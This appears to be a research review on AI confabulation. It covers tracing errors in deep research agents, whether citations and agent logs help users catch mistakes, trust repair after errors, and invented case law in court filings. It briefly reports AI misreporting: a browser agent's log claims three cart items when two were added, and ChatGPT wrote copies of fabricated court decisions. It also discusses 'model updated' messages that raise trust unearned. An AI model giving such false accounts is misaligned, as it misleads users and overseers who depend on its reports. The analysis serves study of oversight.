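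Finding the agent that introduced an error is easier if a checker compares each agent's output only with what that agent received. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for three open-source deep research systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. Their method starts with a badly supported sentence in the final report and checks whether the agent that wrote it had support for it in its inputs. If so, the method checks the agent that supplied those inputs, and continues back until it finds the one that introduced the error. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the method's label (an error category or "no error") matched the human label 76% of the time.

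In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of all errors in the reports were unsupported claims, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Errors appeared in 3.8% of passages copied from a single page, but in 70.8% of sampled sentences from the research notes, which combine several pages.

Based on this diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the copied passages in place of the notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 64.5% to just under 70%, with no measurable loss of quality. The standard errors were three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But passing on the original text is easy, and it removes a step where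 a model could introduce an error.

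## Whether citations and visible steps help users catch errors

Automatic checks miss some errors in an agent's work, and the user is usually the last person who can catch them. Agents give users more to check than a plain chatbot does. A deep research agent attaches links to its claims, and a browser agent may show its plan, a log of its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

Citations and visible steps are meant for users to check. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) argued that citations make it easy to verify generated text, and *ReUseIt* (2025), on agents that automate web tasks, says that explaining each action should let users catch mistakes. But users may instead take a link as a sign that a source supports the claim, or a long log as a sign of careful work, and trust the answer more without looking at either.

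### How citations affect trust and checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested both ideas online with 303 people. Each person asked GPT-4 ten of their own questions and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw zero, one or five citations with each answer. Some got links that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got links taken at random from other participants' questions.

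Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so having five citations rather than one hardly mattered. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

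Participants checked the citations on only 10% of the answers that had any, and 58% of participants never checked one. These figures overstate how much people checked, because "checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People who checked gave lower ratings, perhaps because doubt led them to check or because the address made them doubtful. Their trust in later answers did not fall measurably after they checked a random citation.

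Ding and colleagues did not record whether the answers were true, so their experiment cannot show whether citations help people catch errors. Yazan and colleagues controlled which answers were true in their experiment on warmth. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. The chatbot's prepared answers included working links, and participants could also click a button to open a Google search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

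People relied on wrong answers despite having these tools. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from the chatbot's links. Checking other pages can be a good way to verify a fact, because the cited page may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the cited page supports the claim.

Participants who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This is weak evidence against web search, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with confusing sources and drew the wrong answer options from misleading search results. Participants also chose their own tools, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites earlier research in which accurate search results helped people, but inaccurate ones sometimes left them worse off than if they had not searched.

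### From doubting an answer to checking it

A citation is most useful to someone who already suspects that a claim may be wrong. In October, the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) announced a review of research on this in *Current Opinion in Psychology* by Laura O'Laughlin, a principal at the firm, Simon Blanchard, an academic affiliate, and Professor Aaron Garvey. The article appears to be the published version of *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), released in June. It reviews other people's experiments on chatbots that give advice on behalf of organisations such as shops and hospitals.

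The authors distinguish reliance from two steps that come before it: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking) and verification (using other sources to check it). A check can also fail, so if people check only what they doubt, the chance that they catch an error is

$$P(\text{doubt}) \times P(\text{check, given doubt}) \times P(\text{success, given a check}).$$

Suppose users doubt 40% of false claims, check half of those, and find the error in 70% of their checks. They would then catch 14% of the false claims. Citations good enough to make every check succeed would raise this only to 20%, because users would still not check 80% of the false claims.

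According to the review, nearly every study measures reliance, but many leave out scepticism and verification, and few observe consumers in real settings. The more dependable improvements came from features that made answers easier to check. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that evidence on whether citations do this is limited. It adds that people may find a chatbot more authoritative, and so be less likely to doubt it, when it speaks for their bank or hospital.

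General warnings seem to do little. In one experiment in the review, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people used its diagnostic advice. In another, measures focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims influenced them just as much. This makes sense, since a warning on every answer doesn't show which answer is wrong.

Some people don't use the evidence they already have. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, 537 people across two experiments chose a medication after reading standard information about it and an AI's reply with confabulations of varying severity. With more severe confabulations, people became more confused about where claims had come from, especially the claim of an invented causal mechanism. Someone who forgets that a claim came from a chatbot has little reason to check it. In the second experiment, people explained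 their choices aloud, and those who had seen the more severe confabulations drew less on the standard information.

### Displays of uncertainty and factuality scores

Marking claims individually could help more than a general warning, because it shows users which claims to check. Kim and colleagues, who ran the course-planning experiment, cite evidence that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on an AI. They also cite Do and Geyer (2025), who found that the way a system presented the factuality of its answers affected users' trust.

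Such changes are not necessarily improvements. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024; a different Kim) on expressions of uncertainty in answers to medical questions. Participants could also search the web, which reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. Participants with the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

Factuality scores may also help some users and harm others. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the software flags 7 of the false claims and 9 of the true ones. A user who carefully checks only the 16 flagged claims will catch 7 errors. That is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have caught 2, but a loss for someone who would have checked every claim and caught 9. Experiments on these scores therefore need to record whether users stop checking unflagged claims.

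### Failures that users never mention

Conversation logs give a rough idea of how often users let errors pass without comment. Potts and Sudhof analysed 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). The users had agreed to the release of their conversations in exchange for free access. Three AI models tagged each conversation for signals such as a frustrated user or a corrected answer. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags and judged whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had given any sign of it.

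Opus classified 63% of the conversations as having failed in some way. In 79% of these failures the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. The failures include many things besides confabulation, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted.

The 79% figure overstates how many failures users miss, because it includes users who notice an error but leave without comment. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in 50% of failures.

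The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus on 94% of a sample of 10,000 conversations when both models read the same summaries, but agreement fell to 86% when they read the conversations directly.

The most common type of unmentioned failure was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. The second most common was the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to something other than what the user wanted, which was especially associated with creative writing. The third was the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a confident wrong answer. This type is the closest to confabulation. It was associated with factual subjects, and the false answers often contained specific details and real-sounding sources. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where many users are experts and can test the result.

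Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, but no user was present to object, so this test does not measure whether people have become better at noticing errors.

### Reviewing an agent's work

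The most detailed evidence on supervising agents comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface, Magentic-UI, shows the plan, a log of actions, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. On another task, the agent added only two items to an online shopping cart, but the log recorded three, and a participant believed the log.

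The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task, all with highlighted screenshots. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had looked reasonable. The checklist may be the best of the three, but each display was tested on different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

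In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the log, linked the two, and compared this combined display with the ordinary log. They balanced the tasks across the two displays. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. The first two rows of the table are derived from the published averages.

| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
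| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The checklist helped people catch errors faster, but they didn't catch any more of them. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, only because people no longer rejected two right answers. The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, which might have prompted them to recheck the wrong ones. That difference disappeared with the checklist. The numbers are small, so this finding needs to be replicated, but a plausible reason is that the researchers based the green check marks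 on the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark.

Participants took almost four minutes to review each answer with either display, under a soft limit of five minutes. Many did at least part of the task themselves in the browser, which is a good way to find errors but removes much of the reason for using an agent. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) also points out that double-checking can use up the hours AI saves.

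People who use agents at work seem to review them less thoroughly than this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with 17 developers, who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb, and a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

Watching an agent work is also difficult. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants struggled to follow the web page and the agent's messages at the same time. But users can miss errors when the steps are hidden. One participant who had not turned on previews of the agent's actions did not notice that it had added four croissants to the cart.

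*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people how noticeable various agent failures would be. People who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible did. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so these ratings may overstate how easy failures are to spot. The paper suggests showing users screenshots or short video replays, while *ReUseIt* proposes software that compares an agent's claims with the actual state of the page. Either would have given the participant with the shopping cart better evidence than the agent's own log.

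### When the link works and the page is on topic

Content-grounding failures, in which the cited page is relevant but doesn't support the claim, are probably the hardest errors for a user to see. The link opens, the page is about the right subject, and it may contain many of the same words as the claim. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the web address alone could show that a random citation was irrelevant, but an address can't show whether a relevant page supports the claim.

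One of Yazan and colleagues' questions was which global investment firm had recently committed, in 2025, to a $5 billion fund focused on India. No firm had, but the chatbot's prepared wrong answer was BlackRock. The researchers found that chatbots often failed on this question because sources matched only some of its conditions. Some described 2025 investments by other kinds of organisation, and others described investments by such firms in other years. A user who opened one of these pages would find a real investment in India and have to notice that the date or the type of investor was wrong.

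It also takes longer to find that a page doesn't support a claim than to find that it does. A single sentence can confirm a claim, but a user may have to read the whole page to be sure that nothing on it does. Fan and colleagues' student checkers took about five minutes per claim. In Rao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 links per question and Google's agent gave 113. At the students' rate, checking one claim per link would take almost three and a half hours for OpenAI's agent and more than nine hours for Google's.

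Agents could make citations much easier to check by showing the exact passage that is supposed to support each claim. A reader could then see within seconds that the passage gives a different year from the claim. But the agent would still choose the passage and might leave out a qualification in the next paragraph. The mere presence of evidence can also reassure people. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, a participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

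There is too little evidence on agents to show which displays help. A better experiment would give several hundred people reports from the same agent, with a known mix of true claims, invented links, claims that the cited sources don't support, and false accounts of work done. Participants would be randomly assigned to see the answer alone or with links, supporting passages or a full log of the agent's steps. Researchers would record which sources people opened, how long they spent, which errors they caught and which true claims they rejected. Another group would get only the answer and a search engine, with the same time limit, to test whether the displays help more than an independent search.

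Such an experiment would have to be far larger than the existing ones. People caught 54% of the wrong answers in the checklist study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 64%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.54 \times 0.46 + 0.64 \times 0.36)}{0.10^2} \approx 375$$

judgments of wrong answers for each display, and more if each person made several. The checklist study had 24.

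## Whether trust recovers, and what restores it to the right level

Users who catch an AI system in an error usually trust it less afterwards, and most research on what happens next is about how to restore that trust. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) traces the idea of a machine that manages its user's trust to science fiction, citing HAL 9000 in the film *2001*, and dates research on it to about 2015. Many experiments have since tested what a system should say or do after an error.

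Trust repair raises trust after an error, which is a good aim only if the system deserves that trust. Recalibration brings trust closer to the system's real reliability, which may mean lowering it. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people at first greatly overestimated how well the algorithm would perform. Their estimates became more accurate after they saw it err, so fully restoring their initial trust would have undone that improvement.

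### When a successful repair does harm

Suppose a user gains 1 point by accepting a right answer, loses 3 by accepting a wrong one and gets nothing for rejecting an answer. The assistant apologises after an error, and the apology leads the user to accept 20 answers they would otherwise have rejected. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, about 18 are right and 2 are wrong, so the user gains about 18 − 6 = 12 points. If it is right 60% of the time, about 12 are right and 8 are wrong, so the user loses about 24 − 12 = 12 points.

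Accepting more answers helps only if the assistant is right more than 75% of the time, as with a model's guesses on a test with the same penalty. A study that measured only trust would count both apologies as equally successful.

The calculation assumes that the apology makes the user accept right and wrong answers alike. A response that helped the user tell them apart could be useful even with the less accurate assistant.

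### Recovery through right answers

A run of right answers can restore trust without misleading users, because it gives them real evidence about the system. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (2025), Martell, Baweja and Dreslin studied this kind of recovery at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory by showing 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, participants rated how reliable that answer was and how much they trusted the model overall.

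Trust fell immediately after the error, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and more slowly with each further answer. Reliability ratings recovered much faster than trust did. Some participants still expressed distrust even though the model's later answers were accurate.

This difference in speed makes sense because a reliability rating concerned only the answer on the screen and could return to normal with the next right answer, while trust concerned the whole model, whose record still included the error. The tally rule for calibrated trust produces a similar pattern. The table applies it to a user who starts by expecting 90% accuracy, based on experience equivalent to five answers.

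| Point in the experiment | Tally | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After two right answers | 6.5 of 7 | 93% |
| After the error | 6.5 of 8 | 81% |
| After 4 more right answers | 10.5 of 12 | 88% |
| After 13 more right answers | 19.5 of 21 | 93% |
| After 17 more right answers, at the end | 23.5 of 25 | 94% |

This user regains about half of the lost trust within four answers but needs another nine to regain the rest, so the participants' slow recovery may not have been an overreaction. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may permanently damage trust, but a single session of 20 answers cannot show that.

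Each participant also received one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and have some control. Trust recovered equally well with all three. Everyone had an aid, so the experiment does not show whether any aid was better than none. With about 23 people per aid, it could also have missed a moderate difference between the aids.

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested whether trust recovers after an AI makes many errors. They had 300 people judge a simulated AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, so participants could see whether the AI was right. Others showed obscure animals such as the markhor, or invented shapes with names like "Pyrangle". The AI was right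 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Participants never received the correct answers.

When accuracy dropped sharply, average trust on a 7-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. When accuracy returned to 80%, trust recovered only partly among people who saw no repair message.

Pareek and colleagues treat this shortfall as a reason to combine accuracy with other ways of restoring trust. But a partial recovery may have been the right response. The AI had been right in only 18 of 30 trials, and its accuracy had already dropped sharply once without warning. The most recent trials deserved more weight, but people who did not know why the AI had improved had good reason to trust it less than they had before the drop.

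### Telling users that the model has changed

Most participants in this experiment read a message from the AI before the last ten trials. The AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its underlying model had been updated. The researchers followed the update message with a six-second delay to make it seem more authentic.

The AI performed the same in the last phase whatever message people had read, if any. But people who read about an update ended up trusting it about 0.7 points more than people who read nothing, and more than participants had trusted it before the errors. The update message added about as much trust as the fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% had removed. An apology led to more trust than a denial, but its advantage over no message was only about 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

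If a model has changed, users can reasonably give its old record less weight. The last ten trials would then justify about as much trust as the first ten, but no more. The AI here was a simulation with a fixed error rate, so there was no update. A company could show the same message after changing nothing, or after a change that did not address the error.

Even a genuine update is weak evidence that a particular problem is gone. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got a slightly larger share of its answers wrong on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Fable 5. Users would learn more by comparing error rates before and after the update on the kind of task that went wrong.

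### Apologies and explanations

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which apologies they preferred after different errors. Participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot in a mistake. In one, the chatbot recommends a paper on mindfulness that does not seem to exist. Participants then chose between apologies shown in pairs, all followed by the same replacement reference.

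The rote apology was simply "I'm sorry". The explanatory apology added that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. The empathic apology acknowledged the frustration and wasted time that false citations can cause.

Participants preferred the explanatory apology after a mix-up over time zones and the empathic one after a sexist career suggestion. After the invented paper, they chose the explanatory apology most often, but its lead over the rote one was not statistically significant (p = 0.04, against a threshold of 0.017 to correct for three comparisons).

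Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented paper than after the time-zone error. In their comments on the invented paper, about 20% said their trust would depend on how the chatbot performed later, 18% expressed distrust and 15% expected to change how they used it. Waiting to see how the chatbot performs or changing how one uses it seems a better response to an invented source than simply accepting an apology.

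Only the explanatory apology gave information that could help users calibrate their trust, but it also cast doubt on the replacement reference, because that came from the same chatbot that cannot check its citations. A careful user would look up the replacement too, whereas Alice simply thanks the chatbot. The experiment measured which wording people preferred, not whether it restored their trust, and it had no version without an apology.

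In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people use a customer service chatbot in a simulated online shop, where it either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. For one group, the chatbot made no attempt to repair trust after the error. Compared with that group, trust was higher when the chatbot apologized, explained what had influenced its interpretation, or offered alternative options. Asking the user for help did not significantly raise trust.

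The same researchers later ran an experiment with 261 people. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, human-like responses, such as apologies, restored trust ratings about as well as explanations and alternative options did. But people were significantly more likely to keep using the chatbot after the explanations and options, a difference the ratings did not show.

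People may have continued because the explanations and options helped them finish the task, whether or not they trusted the chatbot more. These errors were also easier to notice than most confabulations, because shoppers know what they asked for, while someone given a citation may not know whether the paper exists. A language model's explanation of its own confabulation is also less dependable, because the model can invent a plausible reason for the error just as it invented the original answer.

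Plain apologies raised trust in the online shop, but in the 2026 comparison of AI and human advisers, a plain apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance.

Admitting an error has a practical benefit when it lets the user fix something. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant. Participants trusted the assistant more when it communicated its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust, and early repair tended to work better than late repair.

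The researchers conclude that communicating failures is important for calibrating trust. Their main result, however, is only that it raises trust, which improves calibration only if trust would otherwise have been too low. Whatever happens to trust, admitting errors early makes them easier to fix. A builder who learns immediately about a misplaced brick has less to take apart, and a litigant who learns about a false citation before filing can still remove it.

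### When a system notices its own error

An unprompted correction can be more informative to users than an apology, because it shows that the system can detect at least some of its errors. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared self-correction with correction by another source. In the study, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that talked about hobbies and food before making a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

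All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, but people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew more highly:

| Who corrected Drew | Fall in belief (points on a 7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because participants rated Drew only once, after the correction, and no group went without a correction. Drew may have lost credibility in all three groups but lost less when it corrected itself. The main tests also appear to cover about 102 people rather than all 120.

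Part of the higher rating may have been deserved, since a chatbot that sometimes corrects itself is more useful than one that never does. But some participants inferred too much from the correction. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", although the experimenters had scripted both the error and the correction. One successful correction is little evidence of how many other errors a chatbot misses, and models often overlook errors in their own output.

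People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction, though the correlation was modest (0.38). This link did not appear when the correction came from outside. Sen and Lee therefore recommend building rapport before errors occur, so that users take later corrections seriously. But rapport may also make false claims more persuasive, as warmth did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

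Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested what happens when a physical robot keeps failing. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a robot arm that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. The arm froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. It then either showed no awareness of the failure, said that something might have gone wrong, or described the problem and, where possible, corrected it.

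Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first, and changed little after that. This stability seems reasonable, because by each later rating the robot had still failed in half of the puzzles.

The difference in trust after repeated and varied failures was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says that repeating the same failure damaged trust less than a series of different failures. Varied failures made the robot seem less intelligent than repeated ones after the second failure, but not after the third.

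People trusted the robot more when it showed awareness of misplaced pieces and failed grasps, but showing awareness made no detectable difference after it froze. A vague admission raised trust about as much as a full explanation followed by a correction, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. This is a problem for calibration because the robot that made the vague admission left its partner to find and fix the error. If people trust a robot equally after either response, trust ratings give developers little reason to build the more useful one.

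### When another system makes the correction

When agents in a product review each other, a visible correction could make users trust the system more, because it caught the error, or less, because it made one. The closest evidence comes from Sen and Lee's experiment. People who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry, the expert chatbot, rated its trustworthiness at 5.29 and its expertise at 5.59, compared with 4.79 and 4.72 for Drew. This suggests that they regarded the two chatbots as separate sources. But Dr. Kerry also had a title and had made no visible errors, so the correction itself may explain only part of the difference.

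The course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues is less direct evidence, because its AI corrected a human adviser. The student chose courses, and in some versions the adviser failed to notice that one was not allowed. The adviser later found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from an AI. Every final schedule was correct. The table shows how likely participants said they were to use the adviser again, on a 7-point scale.

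| Who checked the schedule | No error | Error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, with the rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI, at the adviser's request | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The penalty for an error was smallest with automatic checking, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a checker could protect the reputation of the adviser it corrects. Drew's ratings, by contrast, were lower after outside correction. Timing might explain the difference, because the AI caught the adviser's error before the schedule was final, while Drew's users had already heard and rated the false claim.

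The AI gained no trust from catching errors. Kim and colleagues suggest this was because participants still held the human adviser responsible. They also point out that participants saw no evidence of how certain the AI was.

A simpler explanation is that one success adds little to a good reputation. Someone who expects 90% accuracy based on 20 earlier answers should expect about 90.5% after one more success, but about 86% after an error. Trust in the checker would therefore barely rise even if users gave it full credit, while trust in the adviser would fall noticeably.

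Participants also rated the adviser and AI as a team, which may be the nearest equivalent to a product that combines several agents. They trusted the team's information somewhat less after an error, even though the team had corrected it. This drop may be fair, because the correction showed that the checker worked once but also that the adviser made errors, some of which a checker might miss.

### Interventions aimed at the gap

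Instead of trying to raise trust after every error, a system could estimate whether the user trusts it too much or too little and respond accordingly. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that attempts this. (This is a different Ding from the one who studied citations.) It calculates

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t,$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the user's trust at step $t$ and $M_t$ an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1. A gap above a small threshold, between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task, counts as overtrust. A gap equally far below zero counts as undertrust.

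The researchers tested the system with 15 people, who completed 144 steps of work on hiring, finance or law. The estimate of trust came mostly from whether users accepted the chatbot's outputs and partly from the users' ratings. A hidden researcher sometimes introduced flaws, prompted the model to correct or explain an answer, and recorded how each event affected the system's trustworthiness.

Users' estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 events that made the system less trustworthy. When a general warning to check the output appeared alone while users overtrusted the system, their estimated trust also stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases.

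Corrections narrowed the gap between users' trust and the system's trustworthiness in all six cases of overtrust, while explanations that only added context did so in one of four. These counts are tiny, and the difference arose partly because the researchers' trustworthiness score, $M_t$, rose automatically after a correction but could not rise after an explanation that only added context. In three of the six corrections, the user's trust also rose, and the gap narrowed because the system's score rose faster. The result therefore does not show that users became more careful.

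Improving the answer is still a legitimate way to deal with overtrust, and often better than persuading the user to trust it less. But explanations that only add context risk raising trust without making the answer more correct. Across all situations, trust rose after such explanations in seven of ten cases, although the answers were no more correct than before.

A larger problem is deciding what level of trust the system deserves. Ding and colleagues started every session with a trustworthiness score of 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Users' initial trust averaged 0.658, so the system classified all 15 as undertrusting before they saw any answers. Its standard message for undertrust told users that they could rely on it. Someone deciding whether to believe a legal citation could therefore be encouraged to trust the system because of a general exam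 score. The researchers acknowledge this problem and propose using evidence from the current task, or making no judgment until there is enough evidence.

### Measuring the right level

Most of these experiments cannot show whether trust ended closer to the system's accuracy, because a trust rating doesn't correspond to a particular percentage of correct answers. A rating of 5.59 out of 7 could be too high for one chatbot and too low for another. Researchers could instead ask users how many of the next 20 answers they expect to be right, then count how many are, much as Dietvorst and colleagues did with forecasts.

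Testing the same repair on both a good and a bad system would be even more useful. In the studies by Martell and colleagues and Pareek and colleagues, the AI performed well after the staged errors, so a rise in trust looked like progress. If Pareek and colleagues had kept accuracy at 20% for some of the people who read about an update, they could have seen how quickly those people noticed that the update hadn't helped. If their trust had stayed high, the message would have done harm.

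Short studies with staged errors also leave out much of what makes confabulation difficult to deal with. Participants in Pareek and colleagues' study finished in a median of 14 minutes, and those in Sen and Lee's talked to the chatbot for about 15. Neither group faced real consequences for believing a wrong answer. In ordinary use, someone may act on a wrong answer, keep using the assistant for other work, and discover the error weeks later.

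Users can have the right overall level of trust and still not know which answers to accept. When Pareek and colleagues' participants judged whether the AI had labelled an unfamiliar picture correctly, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They relied instead on how the AI had labelled familiar pictures. The odds that they would agree with the AI about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly.

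This shortcut would mislead someone like Kotchka if his assistant corrected grammar well but still invented court cases.

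## What people and institutions did after public failures

In an experiment, the researchers decide who sees an error and what its consequences are. Outside the laboratory, the person who relied on the AI is often the last to learn of the mistake, and the harm may fall on someone else. If the results of the aversion experiments hold in ordinary life, well-publicised failures should drive people away from AI, but if the experiments without feedback are the better guide, most people should keep using it because they never learn of most errors.

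### Invented citations in court

Courts keep the best public record of confabulation because opposing lawyers check citations and judges write down what they find. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the decisions when their opponents and the court challenged them, and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

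The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" other lawyers. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on confabulated material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The table combines Charlotin's figure for May 2026 with counts from NPR (2025), Vaquill AI (2026) and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

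| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The total is still growing, but new cases may have become less frequent. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

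Some of this decline probably comes from delays in adding cases to the database. The quarterly figures seem to count cases by their own date rather than the date Charlotin added them. On 10 October the database held 2,184 cases in total. By 23 November it held 2,217 from before October (2,334 minus 117), so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older cases in those six weeks. Another 59 third-quarter cases would bring that quarter level with the second.

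In Britain, the count was still rising quickly in the autumn. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker of confirmed and suspected cases, which stood at 76 in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### What the count shows about deterrence

Lawyers and litigants have filed invented citations in more than 2,000 cases since *Mata*, despite publicity and fines. The fines may still have had some effect, because the number of people using AI for legal work grew over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the students who work at law firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

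If AI-assisted filings increased tenfold while detected cases increased fivefold, detected cases per filing would have halved even though the total rose. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If AI use grew by 20% over the same period, cases per AI-assisted filing fell by about 32%. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, and even a known fall in the rate would not show how much was due to penalties and how much to better models.

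The number of errors that courts miss is also unknown. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that there were probably many more cases than his database contained, but he now thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) similarly describes the 719 cases listed by January as a tiny share of American litigation. It adds that invented law is dangerous because of the cases that go undetected.

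Most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. Someone who goes to court once may never hear of *Mata* and has no law licence to lose. Penalties should deter lawyers more, so a count that mixes the two groups could hide an effect on lawyers.

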